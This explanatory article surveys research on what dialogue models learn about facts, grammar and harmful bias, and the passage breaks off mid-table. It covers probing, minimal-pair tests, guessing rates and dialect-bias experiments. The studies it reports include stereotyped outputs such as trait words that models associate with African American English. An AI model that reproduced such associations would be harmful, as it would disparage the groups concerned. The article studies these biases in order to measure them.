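# What dialogue models learn about world knowledge, linguistic structure and harmful bias from their training data

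## Dialogue models, and what it means for one to have learned something

A dialogue model is a language model trained to produce the next turn of a conversation. The term covers the research chatbots of 2019 and 2020, which mostly made small talk, and later AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models learn from text such things as the boiling point of water, the rule that a question calls for an answer, and the stereotype that nurses are women. Their developers enter none of this by hand, and no list exists of what any one model has learned. Researchers have to find out afterwards, by questioning the finished model or examining the numbers it computes.

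### How the models work

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of over 250 studies, describes how they work. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 to 250,000. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, usually between 10 and 100. In each layer, an operation called self-attention mixes information from other positions into each list, so the list for "bank" is different after a sentence about rivers than after one about loans. The list at one position in one layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text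 and repeats the process.

During training, the model predicts each next token of some real text, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix what each layer computes) to give the tokens that actually came next a higher probability. This objective does not distinguish a true sentence from a false one that people often write. It also doesn't treat grammar, facts and manners separately. Whatever helps prediction goes into the same parameters, which is a large part of why it is hard to say afterwards what a model has learned.

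### Two ways of building a dialogue model

The first large dialogue models learned from conversation directly. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DialoGPT*, working at Microsoft, collected comment chains from the discussion site Reddit, written between 2005 and 2017. A Reddit thread branches like a tree, and they treated each path from the opening post to a final reply as one conversation. After filtering they had about 147 million of these, or 1.8 billion words. They joined the turns of each conversation into one long text, closed it with a token that means "end of text", and trained the model to continue it. If the conversation so far, S, consists of tokens 1 to m, and the reply, T, of tokens m+1 to N, then the probability of the reply is

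$$p(T \mid S) = \prod_{n=m+1}^{N} p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

In words: multiply together the probability of each token in the reply, given everything before it. Replying is next-token prediction and nothing more.

At Google, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) took the idea further in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. Their model, Meena, had 2.6 billion parameters, was trained on 40 billion words of public social media conversation, and took up to seven earlier turns as input. They trained it only to lower its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Meena reached 10.2, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing each token from ten equally likely options. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, added a second stage of training for Facebook's BlenderBot. They first trained it on 1.5 billion Reddit comments,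 then on about 460,000 utterances from conversations between paid crowdworkers that were meant to show personality, empathy and knowledge.

Developers of today's assistants first pretrain a base model on very large collections of general text, only part of which is conversation. Chang and Bergen give a range of 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens for the models of their time. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it to imitate examples of good responses, then rewarding it for replies that people prefer or that a second model predicts they would prefer. A common view is that this stage adds little knowledge and mostly changes how the model presents what it already has. The assistant still receives the whole conversation as one long text. Reserved tokens mark where each turn starts and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or the developer's standing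 instructions, and post-training teaches the model what kind of text follows each marker.

The two methods are less distinct than they sound. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions of DialoGPT that started from GPT-2, an early base model. This helped the smallest version most, while the larger ones did about as well from scratch. BlenderBot's two stages closely resemble small-scale pretraining and post-training. The methods differ mainly in what the model is trained on in the first stage. If Meena could name a capital city, it had learned the name from people's conversations. An assistant may have learned the same fact from an encyclopedia, a travel forum or an example answer written for post-training, and we can't tell which from its answer alone.

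### World knowledge, linguistic structure and harmful bias

World knowledge covers facts and common sense. Zhang and colleagues published a few of DialoGPT's answers to simple questions. The model named George Washington as the first president of the United States, gave the boiling point of water as about 212 F and answered that the sun is bigger than the moon. When asked for an animal with black and white stripes, it answered with a black and white striped cat. Four answers are too few to show how often the model was right, but the last one shows that such knowledge can be uneven.

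The cat answer is also good English, and it answers the question as asked. Both are matters of linguistic structure, which in conversation includes grammar, dialogue acts (what an utterance does, such as asking, informing or greeting), the order of turns, and reference from one turn to another. If a user compares two hotels and several turns later writes "book the first one", the model has to work out which hotel the user means. Current models still make mistakes here. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, traces one common type of error to models using a plausible name that came up recently instead of the correct one from earlier in the conversation.

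Harmful bias means stereotyped associations, abusive content or worse treatment of some groups, learned from data. A mild example is a model that addresses every nurse as a woman. Abusive content shows the link to the data most plainly. Roller and colleagues had a 90-million-parameter version of BlenderBot reply to Reddit threads, then ran a classifier for unsafe language over the replies. When the model had trained on Reddit alone, the classifier flagged 17.8% of its replies, close to the 18.5% it flagged among replies by people. After training on the crowdworkers' conversations, the figure was 9.5%. They also had the Reddit-only version continue some of the crowdworkers' conversations, which were much politer. The classifier flagged 12.1% of its replies, against 3.8% of the human ones, so the model's unsafe language came partly from its Reddit training and not just from the tone of the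 conversation it was continuing. Such classifiers make mistakes, and they would probably miss a reply that assumes a nurse is a woman, since no single word in it is offensive.

### Encoded, used and said

Suppose a user writes, "I'm a nurse and I've just moved to the capital of Australia," and a few turns later asks what there is to see there. To answer well, a model needs the fact that the capital is Canberra and has to connect "there" with the city. The user doesn't state their sex. Researchers have used quite different kinds of evidence to decide whether a model has learned something, such as that Canberra is the capital.

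A model *encodes* the fact if someone can read it from the hidden states. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the hidden states while the model stays fixed. Here the probe would use the hidden state at the word "there" to distinguish conversations about Canberra from those about other capitals. A high score alone proves little, because the text contains the phrase "capital of Australia" and a classifier with no access to the model could sort the conversations by that phrase. Researchers therefore need to compare the score with a floor, which is the score that simple features of the text reach without any hidden states.

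A model *uses* the fact if the fact affects its output. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they change the model's internal states and observe the effect on the reply. If they replace the representation of Canberra with that of Sydney, and the suggestions change from the Australian War Memorial to the Opera House, the model was using the fact.

Finally, a model *says* the fact if it states it in an answer. This is the easiest of the three to check, and often the only one an outsider can check in a commercial assistant.

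A model can show some of these without the others, in most combinations. It might name Canberra when asked outright and still send the newcomer to the Opera House. The nurse example is more troubling. A probe may be able to read "woman" from the hidden states although the user never wrote it. That information may have no effect on the model's output, or it may influence the advice even though the model, if asked, denies having assumed anything. A test that only collects stated answers would miss that influence.

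A model can encode, use and output a fact without having learned it from training data. If the user had written "I've just moved to Canberra, the capital," the model could have done all three by copying the fact from the conversation. Any test of knowledge therefore has to keep the answer out of the prompt, and even then it does not show which training text supplied the answer.

### What the study of BERT had established by 2020

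Many of the methods for studying these questions come from work on BERT, a model Google introduced in 2018 that cannot hold a conversation. BERT was trained on passages with some of the words hidden, and learned to predict them from the words on both sides. Two years later, *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveyed over 150 studies of it.

The firmest finding, supported by studies with different tasks and methods, was that information about syntax is most prominent in BERT's middle layers. Researchers who reconstructed the syntactic tree of a sentence had the most success with layers 6 to 9 of the 12-layer version and 14 to 19 of the 24-layer one, while the lowest layers held more information about word order. To test for facts, researchers had BERT fill gaps in sentences, and for some types of relation it was competitive with methods that use a knowledge base.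 But it could infer little from these facts. BERT could supply that people walk into houses and that houses are big, but not that houses are bigger than people. Some of its success with facts also came from stereotypes. It predicted that a person with an Italian-sounding name was Italian even when this was false, and the same association can count as knowledge on one test and as bias on another.

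Rogers and colleagues were concerned that a model may encode information without using it. In one study they surveyed, BERT's predictions did not change when researchers shuffled the input words, cut sentences short, or removed subjects and objects. Either BERT's knowledge of syntax was incomplete or it did not need that knowledge for its task, and Rogers and colleagues thought the second more likely. But another group removed information about parts of speech from BERT's internal states and found that its word prediction depended on that information. So whether a model uses what it encodes seems to vary by linguistic property, and a probe cannot show which properties it uses.

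Researchers could study BERT mostly with existing tools. Probes work on any model that yields hidden states, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the rise of probing to between 2016 and 2019, when much of the work concerned earlier kinds of network. Probing also needs labelled examples, and linguists had been labelling single sentences for decades. BERT was trained to fill gaps in sentences, so researchers could test it with the same task. Anyone could also download it. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models and found that BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT with its variants for 58%. They attribute this to BERT's early availability, strong performance and fit with a wide range of research questions.

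### Why dialogue models received less of this work

In *Open-Domain Conversational Agents*, a position paper from Facebook AI Research that openly favours the group's own work, Roller, Boureau and colleagues (2020) reviewed what chatbots still lacked. They accepted that training on Wikipedia condenses facts into a model's weights, but argued that this falls short of a memory in which facts about, say, Barack Obama are connected and some conclusions are already stored. Research on reasoning had mostly not carried over to dialogue. They also recalled an early chatbot that gave one profession when asked what it did for a living and another when asked about its job. They attributed this to the chatbot having learned an amalgam of all the people in its training data. Using a classifier trained to spot contradictions to choose among candidate replies cut contradictions to about a third, but did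 not change what the chatbot had learned. They wrote that the field lacked a deep understanding of what makes a remark offensive to someone, and that this often depends on the surrounding conversation.

All of this describes the model's output. When a chatbot gives two different professions when asked twice, its hidden states at the second question may no longer carry the first answer, or they may carry it and the model ignores it. A developer would want to know which, since the remedies differ, but reading more transcripts will not help. Yet the same position paper calls human trials the standard for all dialogue research, and Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, knew of no earlier evaluation of open-domain dialogue systems that examined anything beyond the generated text.

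The ratings from such trials were also coarse. In the tests of Meena, Adiwardana and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each reply made sense. A reply failed if it was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong, so the ratings didn't distinguish missing knowledge from losing track of the conversation. A bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" was rated as making sense 70% of the time, compared with 62% for DialoGPT. To catch such generic replies, the researchers also asked whether each reply was specific. This made the ranking of chatbots fairer but didn't show what any of them had learned.

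Dialogue models have been probed so little partly because access was limited. Google did not release Meena, and Microsoft released DialoGPT without the code that generates replies, because the replies were occasionally toxic. But the weights of DialoGPT and BlenderBot were public, so a more likely reason is that conversation is hard to label. People rarely disagree about the subject of a sentence, but a remark has many good replies, and there is no agreed notation for what two speakers have established by the sixth turn. Dialogue researchers also wanted better chatbots, and human ratings measure progress towards that more directly than probes do.

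The shortage may be somewhat less severe than the surveys suggest. Graichen and colleagues excluded models with a separate encoder and decoder, such as Meena and BlenderBot, so their count could not include studies of those two. Chang and Bergen mostly covered models before fine-tuning, which excludes the assistants.

### How far the gap has closed

Researchers now routinely study chat models in interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model, but conversation itself still looks like a minor topic. There seems to be no published count of how many studies follow a model through several turns and how many give it a single prompt. The survey by Barez and colleagues, from November 2026, runs to well over a hundred pages and has headings for features, circuits, probes, steering and tracing behaviour to training data, but none for conversation. This is a crude measure, since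 relevant studies may appear under other headings. In research on syntax, Graichen and colleagues found that models that predict the next token, as most dialogue models do, have overtaken BERT-type models in recent years. Only 19% of the studies they reviewed intervene on the model, so there is still less evidence about what models use than about what they encode.

Much of the early work on evaluating and improving large language models relied on isolated prompts, according to *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction. *TurnWise* (2026) reports that a model's performance on one prompt does not reliably predict its performance in a conversation, because multi-turn conversation is a separate ability that single-turn tests miss. Training on synthetic conversations improved that ability.

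Some research now examines models' internal states during conversation. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) tracks agreement between models as they converse, in both their text and their internal states. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that looks inside models for social bias and representations of the user's traits. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) has the finding with the widest consequences, which is that what a model represents as factual can shift as the conversation goes on. A probe or monitor calibrated on opening messages may therefore be measuring something else by the tenth turn.

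*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests more directly whether single-prompt results carry over to conversations. The researchers trained probes on single questions to detect when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to conversations in which the missing information arrives over several turns. Scores run from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In three of the four models, the probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and late layers, where they had worked on single questions. At the low end of that range, they did worse than guessing because they often got the answer backwards. New probes trained on the conversations reached 0.925 to 0.935, but a simple classifier that saw only the words of the users' turns reached 0.91. When the researchers compared conversations only at the same turn, the words alone gave 0.79 and the probes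 0.79 to 0.81, so most of what the new probes detected may be the users' wording rather than anything the models worked out from it.

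## Testing what the models say about facts, grammar and the conversation

Most of the evidence about what dialogue models have learned comes from their output, which researchers can collect without seeing any hidden states. The output includes the text of the replies and the model's next-token probabilities, which also cover replies it never writes. Researchers can read these probabilities from any model they can download, but usually not from a commercial assistant.

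### Facts from memory

In 2020, developers who wanted a knowledgeable chatbot often gave it a document, such as a Wikipedia passage, along with the conversation. In *Are Pre-trained Language Models Knowledgeable to Ground Open Domain Dialogues?*, Zhao, Wu and Xu (2020) tested whether a model could reply knowledgeably without one. They took three collections of conversations that crowdworkers had written with documents at hand, removed the documents and had models reply using only what they had learned in training. The models were DialoGPT as Microsoft had released it, and both DialoGPT and GPT-2 after further training on conversations from the same collections. For comparison, a system called DRD still received the documents.

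Four annotators then judged replies to 500 conversations on topics common in the training data. They marked whether each reply contained any knowledge and whether that knowledge was correct. A reply with no knowledge counted as not correct, so a low figure in the second column below can come from errors or from small talk. The last column, calculated from the other two, separates these two causes.

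| Model | Replies with knowledge | Replies with correct knowledge | Correct, as a share of replies with knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 33.2% | 21.0% | 63% |
| DialoGPT, further trained | 74.6% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-2, further trained | 77.4% | 47.6% | 61% |
| DRD, with documents | 67.8% | 50.4% | 74% |

Further training more than doubled how often DialoGPT offered a fact, but the facts were no more reliable. The same happened on rare or new topics, where the share in the last column was 54% before the training and 52% after it. The training seems to have taught the model to sound knowledgeable, while the facts probably came mostly from what it had learned earlier. Zhao and colleagues concluded that pretrained models with this kind of training have enough knowledge for such conversations. That looks generous, because about four in ten of the replies with knowledge failed on correctness,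 compared with one in four for the system with documents.

The models tended to get details wrong, such as numbers, dates and places. GPT-2 wrote that Elvis Presley moved to Nashville at the age of 14 in 1926, nine years before he was born. In another conversation, it dated Luca Pacioli's work on accounting to 1795, although the year given in an earlier turn was 1494. The model did not need to remember this second date, since it only had to copy it from the conversation.

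People also leave a lot unsaid in conversation because they take it to be obvious. *Probing Commonsense Explanation in Dialogue Response Generation* (Zhou, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which someone hears that a buyer has been found for their house, and replies that they are happy and were right to hire an estate agent. Neither speaker mentions that people who hire estate agents usually want to sell. To test whether models had learned this sort of common sense, the researchers collected 1,560 explanations of replies, each accepted by all three annotators, and made corrupted versions of them. In the house example, a valid explanation is that finding a buyer causes the happiness. The corrupted versions swapped cause and effect, negated the link, or scrambled or dropped words.

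In one of their two tests, the researchers continued the conversation with the question "why?" and compared the probabilities the model gave to the valid and the corrupted explanation. They call this probing, although they trained no classifier. When the corruption broke the grammar, DialoGPT gave the valid explanation the higher probability 91% to 93% of the time. When the corrupted version was grammatical but illogical, it did so only 46% to 49% of the time, about the same as guessing (50%). BlenderBot scored 58% to 60%, and people scored 90% to 100% on a sample. DialoGPT also gave negated explanations the higher probability about 70% of the time. A larger version of BART, which was also tested, did no better than a smaller one on the logical corruptions, and the smaller one scored only around 60% after training on half of the explanations.

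These models had learned what an explanation sounds like but apparently not how to distinguish a good one from a bad one. They were tiny by current standards, so their scores don't show how well today's assistants would do. The test design is still useful because both options are fluent, so a model can't identify the correct one by fluency alone.

### How often current models guess

Current assistants recall far more, so researchers now also test whether they decline to answer when they don't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, presented a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, among them law, health and software engineering. The test measures recall, and its makers work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. The firm's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions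 that a model answers correctly, and what it calls the hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out every question the model got right. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. "Guessing rate" would be a clearer name. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. Its guessing rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, although only 12% of its responses are false.

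Given this, the figures for autumn 2026 are less alarming than they first appear, but they vary widely between developers. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave November rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Both ran at the maximum setting for effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, gave late-October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

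A model that guesses often can still know a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of the questions correctly. Fable 5.2 also had the best net score, 67, on a scale that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is over half of the questions it did not get right.

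A low rate also doesn't mean that a model knows a lot. LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the results page, 8%, though its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters. The rate also depends on the effort setting. The page lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% with medium effort, while the 11% came from its launch, for which Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports results at high effort. The model presumably has the same parameters at both settings, so this difference cannot come from what it learned in training.

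The clearest case is the change from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to its GPT-6 Astra. In September, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the guessing rate at 92% for Sol and 51% for Astra. Accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points. Most of the improvement was therefore in when the model declines to answer, so a user who judged the two models by how many false statements they made would greatly overestimate how much more the newer one knows.

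Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, when the test came out, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best models have since moved well past that point, even though in October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy. The 51% for GPT-6 Astra in September and the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November therefore come from different sets of questions and do not show that guessing increased.

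### Grammar and minimal pairs

A model can produce good sentences without anyone knowing which grammatical rules it has learned. Linguists test for a rule with a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small way that makes one grammatical and the other not. A standard English example, for subject-verb agreement, is "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". Researchers count the pair as correct if the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

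The usual score is perplexity, the measure that Meena's developers used in training. For a sentence s of |s| tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(s) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. Suppose a model scores "The cats annoy Tim." and "The cats annoys Tim." The probabilities here are invented. The model gives "The" 0.05 and then "cats" 0.001. After "The cats", it gives "annoy" 0.002 and "annoys" 0.0001. In both sentences, it then gives "Tim" 0.001 and the full stop 0.25. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for the grammatical sentence and a twentieth of that for the ungrammatical one. The grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity, about 132 compared with 240, so the model passes.

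Both numbers are high because the sentence is odd, but it is equally odd in both versions, so what the model has learned about cats or people named Tim largely cancels out. The remaining difference comes mostly from the verb ending. The cancelling is imperfect when the sentences differ in length. If a model's vocabulary splits "annoys" into "annoy" and "s", the second sentence has an extra token, and the formula averages six numbers instead of five.

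Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025), in *QFrBLiMP*, applied this method to Quebec French. They took 1,761 sentence pairs covering 20 grammatical phenomena from a Quebec government language guide. They had twelve native speakers choose the better sentence in each pair, and tested 77 models. They could not include closed commercial models, whose probabilities are not available.

Larger models generally did better. Several models always agreed with the guide on the choice between the verb endings -é and -er, which sound alike in French, while the majority choice of the native speakers agreed 93% of the time. This does not make the models better speakers of French, because the guide prescribes a formal standard that native speakers don't always follow. The guide is also freely available online, so the models may have seen some of the same sentences in training.

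The results were worst for orphaned prepositions, which are prepositions without the noun they belong to. Native speakers scored 84%, while Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the models whose results the researchers highlight, scored only 60%. The researchers describe this as a failure to grasp a rare and abstract rule. But many of the models scored between 20% and 50%, and guessing would give about 50%. The lowest-scoring models consistently picked the sentence that is wrong according to the guide. They may have learned a pattern from informal French that the guide does not accept, or they may be responding to another difference between the sentences, such as length.

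Beauchemin and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B scored 96.49% on their French test before instruction tuning, the first part of post-training, and 85.09% after it. They suggest that training for conversation may overwrite some knowledge of formal grammar, but also that the score may have dropped because the tuning was in English.

The drop is weak evidence that instruction tuning damages a model's grammar in general. It concerns only standard negation, one of the 20 phenomena, and amounts to 13 of the 114 pairs. The study's results table gives different figures for the same two models, 94.74% and 89.47%, which would be a fall of 6 pairs. Across all 20 phenomena in that table, the tuned model did worse on ten, better on eight and the same on two, and its average was about half a percentage point lower.

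A simpler test is to ask the model which sentence is grammatical, and this is the only option with a closed assistant. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the two methods and found that the models' answers were generally less accurate than their probabilities. To answer, a model has to interpret the question, apply a notion such as "grammatical" to a quoted sentence and turn the result into a word like "yes" or "A". It may also favour one of those words whatever the sentence. Fluent speakers often can't explain the rules of their language either. A wrong answer alone therefore does not show that a model lacks the rule.

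### Losing track of the conversation

Minimal pairs and factual questions both fit into a single prompt. To test models over several turns, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave 15 models the same tasks in two forms. In one, the model received complete instructions at the start. In the other, a simulated user began with an incomplete request and supplied the rest over several turns. Every model performed worse in the conversations, with an average drop of 39% across six kinds of task (a figure caption in the paper gives 35%).

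The researchers ran each conversation many times so they could divide the loss in performance into two parts: aptitude, which is performance in the best simulated conversations, and unreliability, which is the gap between the best and the worst. Aptitude fell somewhat in the conversations, while unreliability rose a great deal. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied more from one run to the next. They tended to fill gaps in the early turns with assumptions, offer a complete solution too soon and then stick to it when the user's later messages showed that it was wrong.

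A person in that position would probably ask a question first. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh and colleagues (2023) studied how often models do this. They had models supply turns in existing dialogues and counted what linguists call grounding acts, such as asking for clarification or confirming understanding. The models produced fewer of these than people did. Training on preference data reduced the number further, perhaps because people who rate single replies would rather see an answer than a question. The shortage of grounding acts fits with the early assumptions that Laban and colleagues observed, although neither study shows that one causes the other.

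Some researchers disagree about what the loss in conversations means. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that it comes from the interaction, where the model's reading of a vague request differs from what the user meant, and not from a lack of capability. They added a mediator, a component that uses records of past interactions to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions before they reach the model. This substantially reduced the loss for a range of models.

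That result is good evidence that the models can solve the tasks once they know what the user wants. It is weaker evidence that no capability is missing, because the mediator helps work out what the user means from a vague message and the conversation so far. A dialogue model needs to learn that skill too, and it is arguably the main thing that distinguishes conversation from answering exam questions. If Liu and colleagues are right, developers could recover most of the loss by improving how models handle users' requests, but not by training them more on the tasks themselves.

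Post-training may also change how much a model benefits from earlier turns. Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, had 15 models of up to 14 billion parameters classify words as living or nonliving, repeating each target word four times with 1 to 15 other words in between. They measured how much more probable the correct answer became with repetition. In all seven base models, the benefit did not vary with the number of words in between. In six of the eight instruction-tuned models, it declined with distance, though one of these declines was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, repetition made the correct answer less probable. Forty people who did a similar task also benefited less at longer distances, so the decline need not be a defect. Classifying nouns is also very different from remembering a user's requirements, so these results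 do not explain why models get lost.

### Facts that models encode but do not produce

If a model can solve a task in one conversation and fail it in the next, a single wrong answer is a poor guide to what it has learned. The same problem arises with facts. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) measured how large it is by comparing the outputs of three small instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, with what the researchers could read from the models' hidden states.

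They used about 1,700 questions asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question, they collected the model's default answer and sampled 1,000 more. A second language model marked every answer as right or wrong. When the sample didn't include the correct answer from the database, they added it by hand.

They then defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Let Ω be the set of all pairs that combine one right answer a with one wrong answer ã to a question q, and let S be some way of scoring answers. The model's knowledge of q according to S is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

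$$K(q; S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Three of the scores use only the model's output: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The fourth comes from a probe that reads the model's hidden state after it has processed the question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so that the probe would learn to recognise a right answer without learning the facts being tested.

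One of their examples shows how the scores can differ. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones made eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and ranked three of the eight pairs correctly. Scored by its "True" replies, it got five right. The probe ranked all eight correctly, even though Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

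Across the three models and four types of question, the probe always found more knowledge than the best output-based score. The gap averaged 40% of that score, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Llama's gap was smaller largely because Llama was good at judging answers when asked. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced the correct answer. The share was 7.2% when counting only the questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

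Asking the model to judge an answer worked better than reading off the answer's probability in all of these comparisons. Hu and Levy found the reverse for grammar, so no single method is best for testing everything a model may have learned. The two results are compatible because the two sentences of a minimal pair are nearly identical, while "BMW" and "Volvo Buses" differ in many ways unrelated to the question. For example, "BMW" is a far more common string, and an answer's raw probability partly reflects how common the answer is.

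Generating and marking so many answers is expensive, so the study used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gap could be smaller or larger in today's largest assistants. The probe also had an easier task than the model, because it only had to recognise a right answer it was given, while the model had to produce one. The models encoded the facts, but the study does not show that they used them.

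Tests based on answers can still seriously underestimate what a model encodes. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this only to 23.7%, but when the researchers made sure the correct answer was among the candidates, the probe's top choice was right 32.0% of the time. Models with almost the same test score could also differ considerably in what they encoded. Llama and Gemma answered 22.1% and 22.7% of the questions correctly by default, but 34.5% and 27.6% when the probe chose from candidates that always included the correct answer.

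## Testing for harmful bias in constructed prompts and real conversations

Researchers can check a factual answer against a database, but a single reply rarely shows that a model is biased. A model that suggests nursing to one woman may suggest it to men just as often. Most tests therefore change one thing about a person, such as their gender, dialect or name, and compare what the model produces. These tests use different definitions of bias, which causes much of the disagreement about how biased dialogue models are.

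### Gendered words and personas in the early chatbots

In one early study, *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) counted gendered words such as "king" and "she" in six collections of conversations. Male words made up 50% of the gendered words in the most balanced collection and 70% in Reddit comments. Their share was highest, at 73%, in LIGHT, a set of conversations between crowdworkers playing characters in a fantasy world.

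The researchers then trained a model on Reddit comments and LIGHT, and had it reply in LIGHT conversations. Even when the human reply contained only female-gendered words, the model generated male-gendered ones nearly 78% of the time. One of its replies was "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom." Adding more balanced conversations to the training data, and a token specifying which genders to mention, brought the ratio of male to female words close to that of the human replies.

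A word count misses most stereotypes, though. A collection could still have a perfect score of 50% if its female characters did the cleaning and its male characters ruled. Human screening can miss stereotypes too. None of the three annotators who screened LIGHT's characters for offensive content flagged a wife who spends her days washing clothes and cleaning the house.

By 2023, users could tell a chatbot to speak like a particular kind of person. In *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?*, Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2023) defined persona bias as how much a model's harmful behaviour depends on the persona it adopts. They tested BlenderBot, ChatGPT and two small open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, with 162 personas, from "an Asian person" to named politicians. Classifiers passed or failed each reply on five measures: offensiveness, toxic replies to toxic prompts, lack of respect,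 agreement with stereotypes and agreement with toxic remarks. The bias score is the variance of the pass rates across personas. ChatGPT scored highest and Vicuna lowest.

This score measures unevenness, not overall harm, so a model that was equally offensive in every persona would score zero. On average, personas made little difference to the pass rates. The largest change was for toxic prompts, where 83% of replies passed with a persona and 88% without one.

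The models did worst on agreement with stereotypes, with a pass rate of 61%, but that measure is doubtful. It counted any reply with a positive tone as agreement. One reply the researchers present as harmful is Alpaca's remark that it is aware Bangladesh has many sweatshops, which many people would call a fact.

### The same content in two dialects

A model can also treat people differently when nobody has mentioned a group. To test for this, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the matched-guise technique from linguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream",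 and its translation has "I am" instead of "I be". They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and recorded the probability that the model gave to a trait word x as the next word. The score for x is the average log ratio over all n pairs:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid \text{African American version}_i)}{p(x \mid \text{standard version}_i)}$$

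In an example with two pairs and invented probabilities, the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.004 after the African American English version of the first pair and 0.002 after the standard English version, so the log of their ratio is 0.69. For the second pair, the probabilities are 0.003 and 0.002, and the log ratio is 0.41. The score is the average, 0.55, which means "lazy" is about 1.7 times as probable after African American English. A score of zero would mean that the dialect made no difference, and a negative score would mean that the word goes more with standard English. Using a ratio cancels out how common "lazy" is in general, much as comparing the two sentences in a minimal pair cancels out their shared oddness.

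Hofmann and colleagues also ran a version that named the speaker's race and included no dialect. These are the five traits that three of their models associated most strongly with Black people or with African American English:

| Model | Prompt names the race | Prompt contains only the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | dirty, suspicious, radical, persistent, aggressive | dirty, stupid, rude, ignorant, lazy |
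| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
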